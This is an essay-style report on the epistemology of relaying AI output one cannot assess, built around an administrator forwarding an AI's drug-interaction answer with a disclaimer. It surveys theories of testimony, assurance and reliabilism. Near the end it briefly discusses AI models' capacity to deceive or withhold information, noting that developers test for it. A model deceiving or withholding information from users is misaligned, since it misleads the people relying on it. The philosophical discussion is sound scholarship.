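# Passing on AI output one cannot evaluate

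## Passing on a claim one cannot judge

People who use AI systems often pass the answers on to others, and some add a warning that the text came from a model and that they cannot check it. Whether such a message gives its reader any reason to believe the claim is a question for social epistemology, the branch of philosophy concerned with how people come to know things through one another. The question also matters in practice to any organisation that uses AI on subjects its staff have not mastered. In this report, a *relayer* is someone who passes on an AI system's output without being able to judge whether it is right.

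A relayer usually has no way to notice an error. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Sam Illingworth (2026) describes asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to summarise a research article in April 2026. According to the summary, the article proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The article, which Illingworth wrote with Kirsten Jack in 2018, is a qualitative study of poems about environmental change that members of two community groups in Manchester and Bristol wrote in workshops. It did not look at memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in it. The summary also got the year wrong. "I caught this only because the paper is mine," Illingworth writes. Nothing in the wording revealed the error, because the summary had the confident tone of an abstract and a precise percentage makes a sentence seem checked.

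Newer models do better, and Illingworth says that invented references have pretty much stopped turning up. Overclaims now turn up instead, where the source is real but the summary goes further than it does. Illingworth cites a comparison of 4,900 AI summaries with the scientific texts behind them, in which most of the ten models tested generalised more broadly than the originals. The researchers also had expert summaries of 100 medical articles, and summaries of those articles by three of the models were almost five times as likely as the experts' to generalise broadly. A reader can catch an invented percentage by opening the article, but catching an overclaim requires understanding what the study's design can support, and a relayer lacks that kind of knowledge.

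Suppose a hospital administrator with no training in pharmacology asks a model whether patients can take two particular drugs together. The model returns "safe at standard doses". The administrator forwards those words unchanged to a committee, with the honest note "AI-generated, I can't assess this". The committee must then decide how to treat the claim.

### Testimony, assertion and vouching

In philosophy, *testimony* means telling someone that something is so and offering the telling as a reason to believe it. Philosophers disagree about the exact conditions, and whether the administrator's email counts depends on whose conditions one applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out several. C. A. J. Coady requires that the speaker have the relevant competence, authority or credentials, which the administrator explicitly disowns. Peter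 Graham requires only that the speaker intend the audience to believe in that competence, and the email shows the opposite intention. Elizabeth Fricker places no restriction on the speaker's relation to the facts. Jennifer Lackey distinguishes two kinds of testimony, one in which the speaker reasonably means to convey information and one in which the hearer reasonably takes the message that way. On Lackey's account, the email might not be testimony from the administrator, who meant only to report an output, but still be testimony for a committee member who reasonably reads it as information about the drugs.

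On most theories of testimony, a language model cannot testify. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces this view to three assumptions: that a testifier must intend to testify, must be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and must be a possible object of trust rather than mere reliance. Freiman proposes a separate category, "AI-testimony", for output that states a proposition, strikes the hearer as a human's words would, and reaches the hearer with no other human directly involved. The last condition seems to exclude the forwarded email, since a human delivered it. According to *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a language model inherits the products of human testimony without the standing of a testifier, though review and correction may come into play once a person or institution takes up the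 output, which the administrator did only minimally, by forwarding it.

An *assertion* is a statement that a speaker puts forward as true and for which others can challenge the speaker. A person can say a sentence without asserting it, a distinction that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* gives the example "If it is raining, there will be umbrella salesmen in the street". Someone who says this says the words "it is raining" without claiming that it is. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, holds that asserting something means committing oneself to its truth by explicitly presenting it as true. By that standard, the administrator asserts that a model produced the answer and that the administrator cannot assess it. The administrator includes the words "safe at standard doses" in the email but does not present them as true.

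The email can also convey something it does not state. People generally assume that a speaker is trying to be helpful, so a committee that receives an answer to a question it is considering may well infer that the sender thinks the answer is worth having. It may infer this even if the email includes a disclaimer, which is one reason the administrator's position is less simple than the literal wording suggests.

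*Vouching* means accepting responsibility for a claim that someone or something else produced. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) give it a central role in *The Testimony Gap*, where they say that when a person vouches for a machine, its output becomes a commitment that person may have to defend. They add that the person usually needs some way to tell whether the machine is working properly, and a standing that gives the vouching weight with others, such as membership of a profession or a record of sound judgment. The administrator has neither and does not claim to. A *disclaimer* does roughly the opposite of vouching by limiting what the speaker stands behind. It may concern the source ("AI-generated") or the speaker's competence ("I can't assess this"). Even with these disclaimers, the committee does not know how often the model gets such questions wrong, or whether the administrator would act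 on the answer.

### Why anyone may believe what they are told

*Warrant* is whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold, as opposed to merely held or merely true. Suppose a committee member believes the drugs are safe because the answer reads well, and suppose they are safe. The belief is true, and its holder may be quite sure of it, but fluency is a poor ground for a belief about drugs. (Some philosophers distinguish warrant from justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* use the two words interchangeably, and nothing below turns on the difference.)

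Everyone in the debate agrees that people learn a great deal from one another. David Hume, quoted in Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), called reasoning from other people's reports "necessary to human life" and thought no other kind of reasoning was more common or more useful. The debate is about what makes it reasonable to rely on such reports.

*Reductionism*, which descends from Hume, holds that hearers need positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not rest on testimony. "Global" reductionists accept reasons to think that people mostly tell the truth, while "local" reductionists require reasons that bear on this speaker, subject and occasion. Reductionists fear that dropping the requirement would permit gullibility, since one could then reasonably believe any anonymous blogger one had no particular reason to doubt. *Anti-reductionism*, which descends from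 Thomas Reid, holds that hearers may believe what people tell them unless they have, or ought to have, a *defeater*, which is a doubt or a piece of contrary evidence. Its defenders point out that little testimony would pass the reductionist test. To check that people are generally truthful, one has to rely on what other people say. Small children cannot have assessed their parents' record, and a traveller who asks a stranger for directions knows almost nothing about that person, yet both seem to learn something.

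Lackey objects to the default rule with an example in which aliens drop a notebook as you walk home. It appears to be written in English and reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. You have no evidence against the report, but you also have no idea whether the aliens tell the truth or whether the marks mean what they would in English, so believing it seems irrational. Lackey concludes that hearers need some positive reasons to believe a speaker, though weaker ones than reductionists require, and that the speaker must in fact be reliable.

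Under reductionism, the committee's many reasons for trusting the administrator are of little help. Years of honest emails support the claim that a model produced these words, but they have no bearing on pharmacology. The committee would need evidence of the model's record on drug interactions, from something other than a vendor's assurances. Even a good average record might not be enough, at least for a local reductionist. As *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) observes, a source can be right on average and still fail to recognise the limits of its reliability in the case at hand.

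Anti-reductionism looks more generous, but the default trust it allows is trust in people. Reid thought such trust reasonable because human beings are disposed to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to sense when a speaker is not to be trusted. That supports believing the administrator about where the answer came from. Extending it to the answer itself requires supposing either that a model is owed the same default trust or that the administrator has told the committee that the drugs are safe, and the note was meant to prevent the second reading. It is also unclear whether "I can't assess this" is a defeater. The administrator's ignorance removes one familiar reason for thinking the drugs safe, namely that a person who knew better would have objected, but it is not evidence that they are dangerous.

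### Whether a speaker can pass on knowledge the speaker lacks

A separate dispute concerns what knowledge a hearer can gain from testimony. On the *transmission* view, a hearer can come to know something from a speaker's word only if the speaker knows it. Testimony is like memory, which preserves what one has learned but adds nothing to it. The administrator does not know that the drugs are safe, so on this view the committee cannot learn this from the administrator. On the *generation* view, a hearer can gain knowledge the speaker never had.

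The best-known case for generation is Lackey's creationist teacher. Stella rejects evolution because of her faith, but thinks a teacher should present whatever the evidence best supports. She consults reliable books, prepares careful notes and tells a class of fourth-graders that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children seem to learn this from someone who does not believe it and therefore does not know it. According to the summary of Lackey's position in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Learning from Words*, the speaker's reliability as a speaker matters, not their reliability as a believer.

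Stella, however, reads the evidence, understands it and endorses the lesson as the best-supported account, so she is not merely relaying it. *On Testimony and Transmission*, by Carter and Nickel, offers a closer match. Rupert, who has laryngitis, cannot connect to his home wifi. His eight-year-old son Ian rings the internet provider, reads out Rupert's written questions and repeats the answers, without understanding either. Rupert fixes the connection. He has apparently learned what to do from a child who did not know it. Defenders of transmission can answer that Ian was not testifying but passing on hearsay, meaning someone else's words, with no independent view of their reliability, much as a voicemail machine would. The administrator is in Ian's position but understands enough to add a warning.

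Defenders of transmission can also fall back on a weaker demand. Lackey (1999), in *Testimonial knowledge and transmission*, distinguishes the demand that every speaker in a chain must know from the weaker demand that at least the first must. Stella's textbook authors and Rupert's provider knew, so both cases meet the weaker demand. In the administrator's case, it is less clear who or what comes first in the chain. It might be the pharmacologists whose writings went into the model's training data, if the answer really descends from something they established, or it might be the model. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) credits such systems with a kind of "animal knowledge", which means getting the facts right reliably without access to the reasons for them. Whether that would satisfy the weaker demand depends on what counts as knowing.

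Carter and Nickel think the weaker demand fails too. In their example, a physicist detects a particle whose existence would refute a religious tenet the physicist holds. Two colleagues of the same faith repeat the experiment and referee the paper, and Stella, now teaching high-school physics, presents the result. Nobody in the chain believes it, yet the students seem to come to know it. Baggio, in *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems*, extends the argument to machines. Baggio imagines a patient, Tom, who has had unexplained weakness and paralysis for five years. Tom's partner enters the symptoms and scans into a diagnostic system, which has no beliefs, and it suggests a rare neurological disorder and an antibody test to confirm it. The partner takes this to Tom's doctors, who review it and confirm the diagnosis. Baggio concludes that the system generated knowledge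 nobody had before.

Not everyone accepts these cases. Graham (2006) argues in *Can Testimony Generate Knowledge?* that the schoolteacher example does not refute the orthodox view, although Graham had also offered counterexamples to that view. Even if all the cases are accepted, the committee is not much better off. Each case has a sound procedure somewhere in the chain: Stella's reading, the repeated experiment, or the antibody test. Tom's partner relayed a suggestion just as the administrator did, and this did no harm because the suggestion ended up with people who could assess it. If testimony can generate knowledge, the administrator's email might do so too, provided that the model is reliable on this subject or somebody on the committee knows pharmacology, but the email itself establishes neither.

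### Three questions and three views

Arguments about forwarded AI output tend to conflate three questions: what the reader may believe, what the relayer may say, and who is to blame if the claim is wrong. Answering one does not necessarily settle the others. In another of Lackey's cases, an eye doctor warns Persia that her drops will make her sight unreliable for three hours. The doctor is mistaken, but Persia has no reason to think so. She ignores the warning, sees a badger in the car park and tells her friend Fred. Given the warning, Persia should not have been so confident. Fred, who knows nothing about the drops and has good reason to trust her, may reasonably believe her. The administrator's email could be the reverse case, in which the sender said nothing improper but the reader has no adequate reason to believe the claim.

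Blame is again a separate question. Sparrow and Flenady warn that people who want to rely on machines may end up holding someone responsible for claims that person could not have vouched for. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* argues that researchers who hand work to AI remain fully responsible for mistakes in what they report, and may sometimes share that responsibility with those who designed and sold the tool. The two positions are compatible, because researchers put their names to their results, while the administrator expressly did not vouch for the answer. If the committee approves the combination and a patient is harmed, the committee can hardly complain that the administrator assured it of anything, but it might still complain that the administrator sent the answer at all.

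There are three views of such messages. On the *answerability view*, a claim has the authority of testimony only if a suitable person answers for it, and nobody has yet done so for "safe at standard doses". On the *instrument view*, AI output is evidence in proportion to its reliability, and a faithful report passes that evidence on. The administrator's ignorance of pharmacology then matters no more than a nurse's ignorance of how a thermometer works. On the *labelling view*, people who pass on a claim have met their obligation if they say where it came from and that it hasn't been checked. The committee is then responsible for what it does with the answer.

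The labelling view mainly concerns what a relayer may say, and the other two mainly concern what a reader may believe, so a person could consistently hold the instrument and labelling views together. The disagreements, some of them conceptual and some open to experiment, are these:

- whether the email gives the committee any reason to think the drugs safe before a competent person stands behind the claim;
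- whether people may put forward a claim that they could not explain or defend if someone challenged it;
- whether readers trust a claim less when it carries such a note, and whether they adjust by the right amount;
- whether the note stays with the claim once committee members remember it or repeat it to colleagues;
- whether the same answer from five relayers is better evidence than the answer from one;
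- whether a relayer can take the claim back if it proves false;
- how much a reader without pharmacology could check alone.

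## The view that someone must answer for a claim

The answerability view starts from a similarity between telling and promising. In 1946 the philosopher J. L. Austin observed that people who receive a promise may rely on it and make further promises based on it. He thought claims to knowledge worked in much the same way. If someone says "I know", the hearer may claim to know too, and a speaker who says it lightly may be responsible for getting the hearer into trouble. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, defends Austin's remark against the natural objection that a hearer often doesn't know the speaker's grounds and so can hardly inherit them.

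### Giving one's word

Hinchman and Richard Moran are leading defenders of the *assurance theory* of testimony, according to which speakers give hearers a reason to believe something by taking responsibility for its truth. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, contrasts this reason with ordinary evidence. Suppose you see a friend go to the fridge, obviously for another beer. You now have evidence that there is beer in the fridge. If your friend tells you there is beer, your friend has also chosen to answer for your belief, and you can complain to them if the fridge is empty. Lawlor (2019), in *Telling as Joint Action*, quotes Moran's description of such a speaker as "a kind of guarantor".

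A right to complain does not obviously make a claim more likely to be true. Peter Graham reconstructs an explanation of why it would in a review of Moran's later book, *The Exchange of Words*. Speakers who give an assurance expose themselves to criticism if they cannot back it up. People seldom take that risk without good grounds, so the hearer can infer that the speaker has them. On Moran's account, a bystander who overhears can draw the same inference, much as any driver, not only the police, can expect others to keep roughly to an enforced speed limit. Hinchman holds that only the person addressed gets the special reason to believe the claim.

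Graham accepts that people sometimes give assurances of this kind but doubts that they are the core of testimony. Small children tell adults where their toys are, and adults learn from it, although the children have hardly guaranteed anything. If that is right, people can inform one another without anyone answering for the information, and the assurance theory describes only one important kind of telling.

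The theory is most useful here for its implications about disclaimers. Hinchman imagines someone who thinks that the Liar Paradox (the puzzle raised by the sentence "This sentence is false") comes from St Paul's letter to Titus. An alert speaker replies that philosophers discussed it much earlier, "but don't take my word for it", and names the book to look in. A groggy speaker says the same thing, then hesitates and admits to being unsure. According to Hinchman, both speakers stop asking the hearer to trust anyone's word for the claim, but only the groggy one also withdraws the assertion.

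The administrator's note both points the committee to another source ("AI-generated") and removes any suggestion that the administrator holds a view ("I can't assess this"). But the alert speaker's source is a book that settles the question, whereas the committee can only ask the model again. The administrator still answers for quoting the model accurately, and the committee could rightly complain about a misquotation.

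Graham also remarks that a speaker can hedge an assertion but not an assurance. On Moran's account, then, the administrator could not partly guarantee the answer. A pharmacist with doubts could instead give a full assurance of a weaker claim, for instance that the combination is probably safe, but the administrator is in no position to give even that assurance.

### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady apply a related idea to machines, beginning with the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion. For Brandom, to assert something is to take on a commitment. Someone who says that an object is made wholly of copper has to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is made wholly of aluminium, and owes others reasons if they challenge the claim. Speakers keep track of one another's commitments, a practice Brandom calls "deontic scorekeeping" ("deontic" means having to do with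 duties and permissions). The commitments extend to conduct. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire, with no idea that anybody ought to leave. The child has said the words without grasping what they commit a speaker to. Asserting is therefore an act, and others can praise or blame people for it, or punish them in cases such as professional malpractice.

The next premise is that nobody can hold a machine morally responsible for what it does. Sparrow and Flenady report near consensus on this among writers on AI ethics. They explain that holding someone responsible makes sense only if we can imagine that person feeling remorse, and that we tell remorse from irritation by looking at faces and listening to voices. They ask what it would mean to say that something resembling a filing cabinet felt remorse. They admit that this explanation is controversial,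 but their argument needs only the premise, which other philosophers accept for other reasons.

If only someone who can be responsible for a claim can assert it, and machines cannot be responsible, then machines cannot assert anything. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's output is "evidentially worthless" unless a human being vouches for it. They call this the testimony gap, and they think people overlook it because somebody has usually vouched for the output already. On their account, a patient who trusts a hospital scanner is really trusting the people who designed, approved and maintain it.

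Suppose a pharmacist vouches for the model's answer and then, when a colleague disputes it, replies only that the answer came from the model. Sparrow and Flenady, using a distinction from the philosopher John McDowell, call this an exculpation rather than a justification, because the pharmacist is asking to be excused and has not supported the claim. A justification would give reasons for relying on this model about drug interactions. The administrator's note is different because it came before anyone had relied on the answer, so the administrator is not trying to escape a commitment already made.

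The person who vouches for a machine need not be able to explain how it works. It may be enough that their peers recognise their sound judgment, and that they have observed the machine over time and found it reliable. The community that relies on the machine decides who qualifies, and it can change its mind, as later judges can depart from precedent in common law. It also has to consider what people use the machine for. In predictive policing, where software guides police attention, an engineer's truthful statement that a system works reliably does not settle whether officers should act on it by arresting members of a minority they have long over-policed. These conditions are loose, and a community can recognise the wrong people. Sparrow and Flenady accept this, and say that the gap can be covered but never filled.

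### What readers do with an assertion

*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (TsviBT, 2025), an essay on the online forum LessWrong, makes a similar case with less theory by looking at what readers do with assertions. Readers informally keep track of who tends to be right about what, trusting one acquaintance on mathematics and another on handling emotions, so asserting something puts some of the speaker's reputation at stake. Readers also ask for examples and definitions, and ask which alternatives the speaker rejected and where the speaker is still unsure.

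Sometimes they trace a claim back to its origin. In TsviBT's example, David thinks people should ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got their information from Eve, David needs to know that and talk to Eve. AI output makes this tracing difficult. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* predicts that training preserves the general patterns of human testimony more consistently than it preserves who said something, where it came from or what counted against it. Even if "safe at standard doses" derives from the work of pharmacologists, it may be impossible to trace the claim back to them. A claim can be traced if the model cites its sources, but then its support comes from the cited work, which somebody has to read.

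TsviBT also sees little reason to post AI text that contains nothing surprising. If the text does contain something surprising, people who have not investigated it thoroughly do not know that it is correct well enough to publish it, and people who have investigated it could write something better themselves. The claim about people who have investigated is weaker because, as one commenter replied, making text readable is a separate skill that not everyone who understands a subject has.

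The part about people who have not investigated seems to describe the administrator exactly. But TsviBT's proposed rule is that people should not share AI text as if someone had written it, and the administrator did not do that. TsviBT also objects to people who disown a claim only after it turns out to be wrong, but makes an exception where the context had already made their attitude clear, as the administrator's note did. The remaining complaint is that the administrator has asked the committee to spend time on a claim that nobody has looked into.

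### Who could answer for the drug claim

If Sparrow and Flenady's premises are right, the model cannot answer for the claim "safe at standard doses". The company that developed it or a regulator could, if either had vouched for its answers about drug interactions, but nothing in the email suggests that either did. That leaves only the administrator, who has declined. A committee member who believes the claim anyway, and then has to defend it to a doctor on the ward, cannot refer the doctor to anyone who will answer for it.

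Deleting the note would not help, since the administrator is not qualified to vouch for the answer. Without the note, the committee might reason as Moran suggests and mistakenly suppose that nobody would forward such a claim to a hospital committee without good grounds. The note helps to prevent that mistake. On the answerability view, then, the administrator was right to add the note, but the committee still has no testimony that the drugs are safe.

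The email may still be useful, because it gives the committee something to check. If the hospital's pharmacist examines the answer and approves it, the committee can believe it on the pharmacist's word. One reader of TsviBT's essay described a better kind of message, in which the sender gives testimony about a document summary by saying that they asked a model to write it, reviewed it closely and think the model did a great job.

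The law sometimes assigns responsibility to a party that never offered to take it. Columbia Journalism Review reports that a German court held Google liable for false information in AI Overview, the AI-written text in its search results. The court described that text as the result of an algorithm, not the expression of anyone's conviction. A company that expects to pay for errors has a motive to prevent them, which may give users some reason to trust what they read. This is not quite the reason Moran gives, which depends on a speaker freely choosing to take responsibility for a particular claim.

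### The parrot that says "red"

Sparrow and Flenady compare AI output to the squawk of a parrot that Brandom describes. Its trainer has taught it to squawk "Rawk! That is red!" reliably whenever it sees something red. The parrot makes no judgment and takes on no commitments. Yet Brandom grants that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is there, because the squawk is a reliable sign of red things, as a photocell's signal would be. By the same reasoning, if the model's answer "safe" is correct often enough, the committee has some reason to believe the claim before anyone has vouched for it.

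Sparrow and Flenady report this concession themselves. They add that a person may watch a machine over time, conclude that it tracks something and form beliefs accordingly, but that the person is responsible for doing so. This point is about responsibility and does not support the claim, which seems too strong, that output is worthless as evidence when no one vouches for it.

Brandom is right that a human observer's report gives a listener more than a parrot's squawk does. The squawk is evidence only in the way a photocell's signal is, while the report also gives the listener a claim to reason from and someone who has to accept its consequences. A pharmacologist who tells the committee that the combination is safe can be expected to say whether this holds for patients with failing kidneys, or to qualify the claim. A model's record supports its answers only for the kinds of cases it was tested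 on. If testers had tried the model only on questions about otherwise healthy adults, its success would be weak evidence about anyone else. The defensible form of the answerability view is therefore that the model's answer lacks the authority of testimony. The answer's value as evidence depends on how reliable the model is.

*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) argues, by contrast, that people who use AI output to form beliefs and make decisions have already granted it epistemic standing, and that they adjust their trust by subject and track record, as they would with a speaker. But people also trust a bathroom scale less after it gives wrong readings, and they don't regard it as a speaker. The paper is mainly concerned with people who rely on models about most subjects but dismiss all model output about the models' own inner states. Its charge of inconsistency has some force against them,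 but less against Sparrow and Flenady, who deny that machines testify about anything.

### Replies about sources, proofs and shared authorship

One commenter thought TsviBT's essay should have said only that people should not cite dubious sources, human or not, without checking them. The commenter also considered most recent models more reliable than most people. Defenders of the answerability view can accept much of this. The committee would have been no better placed if the administrator had forwarded an anonymous forum post with the same note. But if the administrator had forwarded a remark by a named pharmacist at another hospital, the committee could have telephoned the pharmacist. The difference is whether there is anyone to ask, and with human hearsay there often is, though not always.

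Other readers pointed out that they value much text for its accuracy, whoever wrote it. One compared two imaginary posts. The first gives a 2,000-digit number that anyone can easily verify as a counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, a claim in number theory. The second contains interviews in which Vietnam veterans describe human rights abuses. If readers learned that a model had generated both, the number would be as valuable as before and the interviews would be worthless. Readers seem to need someone to answer for a text when they have to take part of it on trust. The drug answer is an awkward case because its correctness, like the number's, does not depend on its author, but the committee can no more check it than it can check a veteran's memories.

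Another complaint was that the essay treats AI text as a single category. In practice, use ranges from asking a model for one synonym to posting whatever it returns, and most serious users are somewhere in between. TsviBT partly concedes this, writing that the objection applies less the more people change the text. Sparrow and Flenady's test handles the middle cases better because it does not depend on who chose the words. A pharmacist who has checked the model's answer can vouch for it without changing a word, but an editor who knows no pharmacology cannot vouch for it even after rewriting every sentence.

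### What depends on machines lacking minds

Some of these arguments would fail if AI systems could hold beliefs or bear responsibility. TsviBT's claim that a sentence by a language model is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason" rests on a view of what models were like in 2025. Commenters disputed that view at the time, pointing out that models already corrected themselves and looked up new information when a task required it.

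Sparrow and Flenady's premise about responsibility is open to challenge too. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, imagines a household assistant that gives the wrong time for a film, apologises when the user complains, and promises to be more careful. Many philosophers would say that the company makes these commitments through the assistant, as its proxy. Löhr disagrees, because commitments in conversation hold between a particular speaker and a particular hearer, and people cannot make sense of these exchanges without ascribing the commitments to the chatbot itself. Either chatbots do not really speak, then, or we should broaden our notion of responsibility to include them, and Löhr prefers the second option. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) takes the opposite side. It uses Brandom's account of scorekeeping, in which speakers keep track of one another's commitments, to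 argue that people assess a machine's outputs in this way but the machine keeps no score and cannot hold commitments itself.

If Löhr is right, the model might in some sense answer for the drug claim. But this probably would not give the committee the kind of reason Moran describes, which depends on the speaker having something to lose. The model loses nothing by apologizing, so its apology is little evidence that it took care.

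The case against relying on the administrator holds whether or not AI text is anybody's testimony. One reader of TsviBT's essay observed that it is not the sender's own. Another said that nearly the same objections would apply to hiring a human ghostwriter. If a human pharmacologist had written "safe at standard doses", the administrator would still have been unable to explain or defend it. The committee could have questioned the pharmacologist, however, and the nature of the machine matters only on this point.

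### A demand for certificates

*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (Jülich, 2026) proposes a stricter rule that does not depend on whether models can assert anything. Under this rule, an AI system in a high-stakes domain such as health should give a flat yes or no only if it can produce a certificate, a statement of its grounds that auditors can check and the public can contest. Otherwise it should answer "Undetermined". Jülich considers reliability insufficient because a good average record does not show what supports a particular answer.

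In Jülich's example, citizens ask a chatbot whether a cabinet secretary engaged in serious corruption over oil leases. A declared standard breaks the question into parts. Among other things, the secretary must have awarded the leases on favourable terms, received a benefit in exchange, and received at least $500,000. The system works out the range of amounts consistent with the records. The part about the amount is established if the bottom of the range is at or above the threshold, refuted if the top is below it, and open otherwise. Early records give a range of $300,000 to $800,000, so this part remains open. After a congressional committee publishes subpoenaed documents, the range becomes $760,000 to $840,000, which establishes it. The same documents and the committee's findings settle the other open parts, so the chatbot may now say yes.

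A denial is harder to justify than an affirmation. A system's failure to find a corrupt payment does not establish that there was none, since one may have gone undocumented. "Safe at standard doses" is a similar kind of denial. Under Jülich's rule, a model could give that answer only with evidence that met a declared standard for ruling out harm. Finding no report of a harmful interaction would not be enough.

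Jülich says explicitly that a certificate provides grounds for a claim but no one who takes responsibility for it, and that taking responsibility does not provide grounds. A pharmacist who signs off an answer without reading it has only taken responsibility. The institutions that set the standard must also defend it, including awkward choices such as the $500,000 threshold. The proposal also assumes that someone has already identified which sentences in a model's output are claims that need certificates, and how to test them. That is fairly easy for a single answer about two drugs, but much harder for several pages of advice.

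## The view that AI output is evidence, like an instrument reading

A nurse who reads 39.5°C on a working thermometer has good reason to think the patient has a fever, even though a thermometer can't vouch for its reading or defend it. A doctor who hears the figure from the nurse has almost as good a reason. The instrument view treats the model's "safe at standard doses" in the same way. Its main support comes from *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief has warrant when the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. Reliabilists think a good average record can be enough to support a flat answer, while under Jülich's certificate rule such a record cannot support one.

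### Instruments and honest reports

*Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024) summarises two conditions that the philosopher Ernest Sosa proposed for warranted belief based on an instrument. The instrument must be reliable in the situation, and its user must have some non-arbitrary basis for assuming that it is. Having seen the instrument work many times, or having heard from others that it works, is enough to meet the second condition. Sosa thinks human testimony gives us knowledge in much the same way, because speakers, like instruments, regularly indicate the truth.

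Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, reject both halves of this comparison. They argue that testimony in general is not reliable, because people say many false things, and that no instrument is perfectly reliable either. Even the best atomic clocks tick at slightly different rates, and the official second comes from a weighted average of several of them. Iizuka replies that someone who looks at a clock showing 1:55:06 normally believes only that it is about 1:55, and a tiny error does not undermine that belief. A defender of the instrument view can add that reliability comes in degrees, so a poor instrument still gives weak evidence.

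Elizabeth Fricker denies that thermometers testify. According to Freiman and Miller, she still grants that travellers who discover that a machine produces an airport's departure announcements have lost no reason to believe them, because the announcements relay what is known. Somebody at the airport knows when the plane leaves, but it is much less clear that anybody knows the administrator's two drugs are safe together.

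### Whether the source has to know

The requirement that a source must know can be stated formally as a *counter-closure* principle. *Closure* principles describe how knowledge extends from premises to the conclusions people draw from them, and counter-closure principles work backwards, from knowledge of the conclusion to knowledge of the premises. For testimony, this means that a hearer can come to know something from a speaker's word only if the speaker knew it, as the transmission view requires.

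Baggio first attacks the equivalent principle for inference, using a case by the philosopher Ted Warfield. Someone with a meeting at 7 p.m. looks at an expensive watch, reads 2:58 and concludes that they are not late. The time is really 2:57. The premise is false, so nobody could know it, but the wearer surely knows the conclusion. If they had learned of the error, they could still have relied on the belief that it was about 2:58. In a contrasting case, a student concludes that someone in the class owns a Ford because a classmate, Nogot, appears to own one. Nogot does not, but another classmate does. The student is right by coincidence, and learning the truth about Nogot would leave them with no grounds for the conclusion. A true answer from a model could resemble either case, depending on whether it came from a sound method or from luck.

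For testimony, Baggio relies on Lackey's schoolteacher, Stella, who taught evolution from good books without believing it. One objection is that Stella is only a conduit and the children learn from the books. Following Lackey, Baggio answers that a creationist could also have written the books, and that if Stella had believed the lesson, everyone would credit her with teaching it. The instrument view is compatible with the objection. On that view, the committee's reason to believe the claim is as good as the model is reliable, and this holds if the administrator is only a conduit.

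Stella's disbelief does not count against her lesson because her opinions have no effect on what she teaches. The administrator's lack of an opinion does not count against the model's answer either. But Stella can tell a biology textbook from a pamphlet and chooses her sources accordingly, while the administrator may have used this model because it was already open in a browser tab.

Baggio also discusses AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicted protein shapes that biologists had been unable to work out. This is awkward even for the weaker principle that only the first link in a chain has to know, since no human knew those shapes beforehand. Biologists could still rely on the predictions because scientists had compared AlphaFold's earlier predictions with structures that laboratories had already determined. So the source apparently does not need to know anything, as long as it is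 reliable and someone has evidence that it is.

### What to call a belief that comes from a chatbot

Philosophers have tried to classify the beliefs that people form from chatbot output. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, starts from two definitions by Sanford Goldberg. A person forms an instrument-based belief by relying on an instrument's output, and a testimony-based belief by relying on another speaker's testimony. For Goldberg, the difference concerns who is open to criticism. If a speaker tells us something false, we can ask whether the speaker was careless or irrational. If a computer's output is false, we blame the programmer or our own use of the program, and never the computer itself, according to a passage Freiman quotes in the later paper on "AI-testimony".

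Freiman thinks neither definition suits chatbots. Theories of instruments deal with signs, such as the green light on a phone charger. They address whether the light works and whether the owner can see it, but they barely address the statement "the battery is full", which the owner supplies. A chatbot's output is already a statement. Theories of testimony do deal with statements, but they assume a human speaker. Freiman does not count the output as collective testimony from the people whose writing went into the training data, because they had no intention of giving it. He therefore proposes a third category, "technology-based belief".

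A new category does not tell anyone when to believe a chatbot, and Iizuka objects that Freiman's first proposal gives no conditions for justification. The later proposal does include one, which is that a person who receives AI-testimony gains knowledge if the statement is true. This definition does not require the chatbot to be reliable, so one that guessed at random would apparently give its users knowledge whenever it guessed correctly. The definition therefore needs at least one more condition.

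Billy Wheeler, whose 2020 paper on robot testimony Iizuka discusses, counts a machine as a testifier if it can deceive people or withhold information when the situation calls for it. Wheeler holds that people can gain justified beliefs from such a machine only if it is reliable. Iizuka doubted that chatbots like ChatGPT had this ability to deceive or withhold, but that doubt is less plausible now that developers test their models for deception. Oddly, under Wheeler's criterion, stronger evidence that a model is a testifier is also more reason to worry about what it tells people.

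Iizuka proposes classifying these beliefs by what the recipient does with the output. Someone who accepts it at face value regards the source as a testifier. Someone who works out a different conclusion from it regards the source as an instrument. People who set their clocks ten minutes fast treat them as instruments when they read 1:55 and conclude that it is 1:45. This works only if the clock's error is stable, so it would fail with a clock that is sometimes five minutes slow and sometimes four hours fast. One can treat people this way too, as in the story of the investor Joseph Kennedy, who heard a shoeshine boy recommend shares and decided it was time to sell. Treating a person as an indicator is a little disrespectful, but few users will worry about that with a chatbot, and millions of them can share what they learn about its quirks.

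This idea could help the committee if, for example, the hospital's pharmacist has noticed that the model answers "safe" whenever it finds no harmful interaction on record. The committee should then read the answer as "no interaction on record", a weaker claim that the output supports much better. The administrator could not have made that correction. Iizuka's own examples also depend on expertise. In one, ChatGPT kept translating the philosophical term "defeat" into a Japanese word for losing, and Iizuka could fix the translation because he or she knew the right word.

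If nobody can make such corrections, the committee has to accept the answer as it is or ignore it. Reliabilists will then ask how often the model is right, however they classify its answers.

### How much evidence the answer provides

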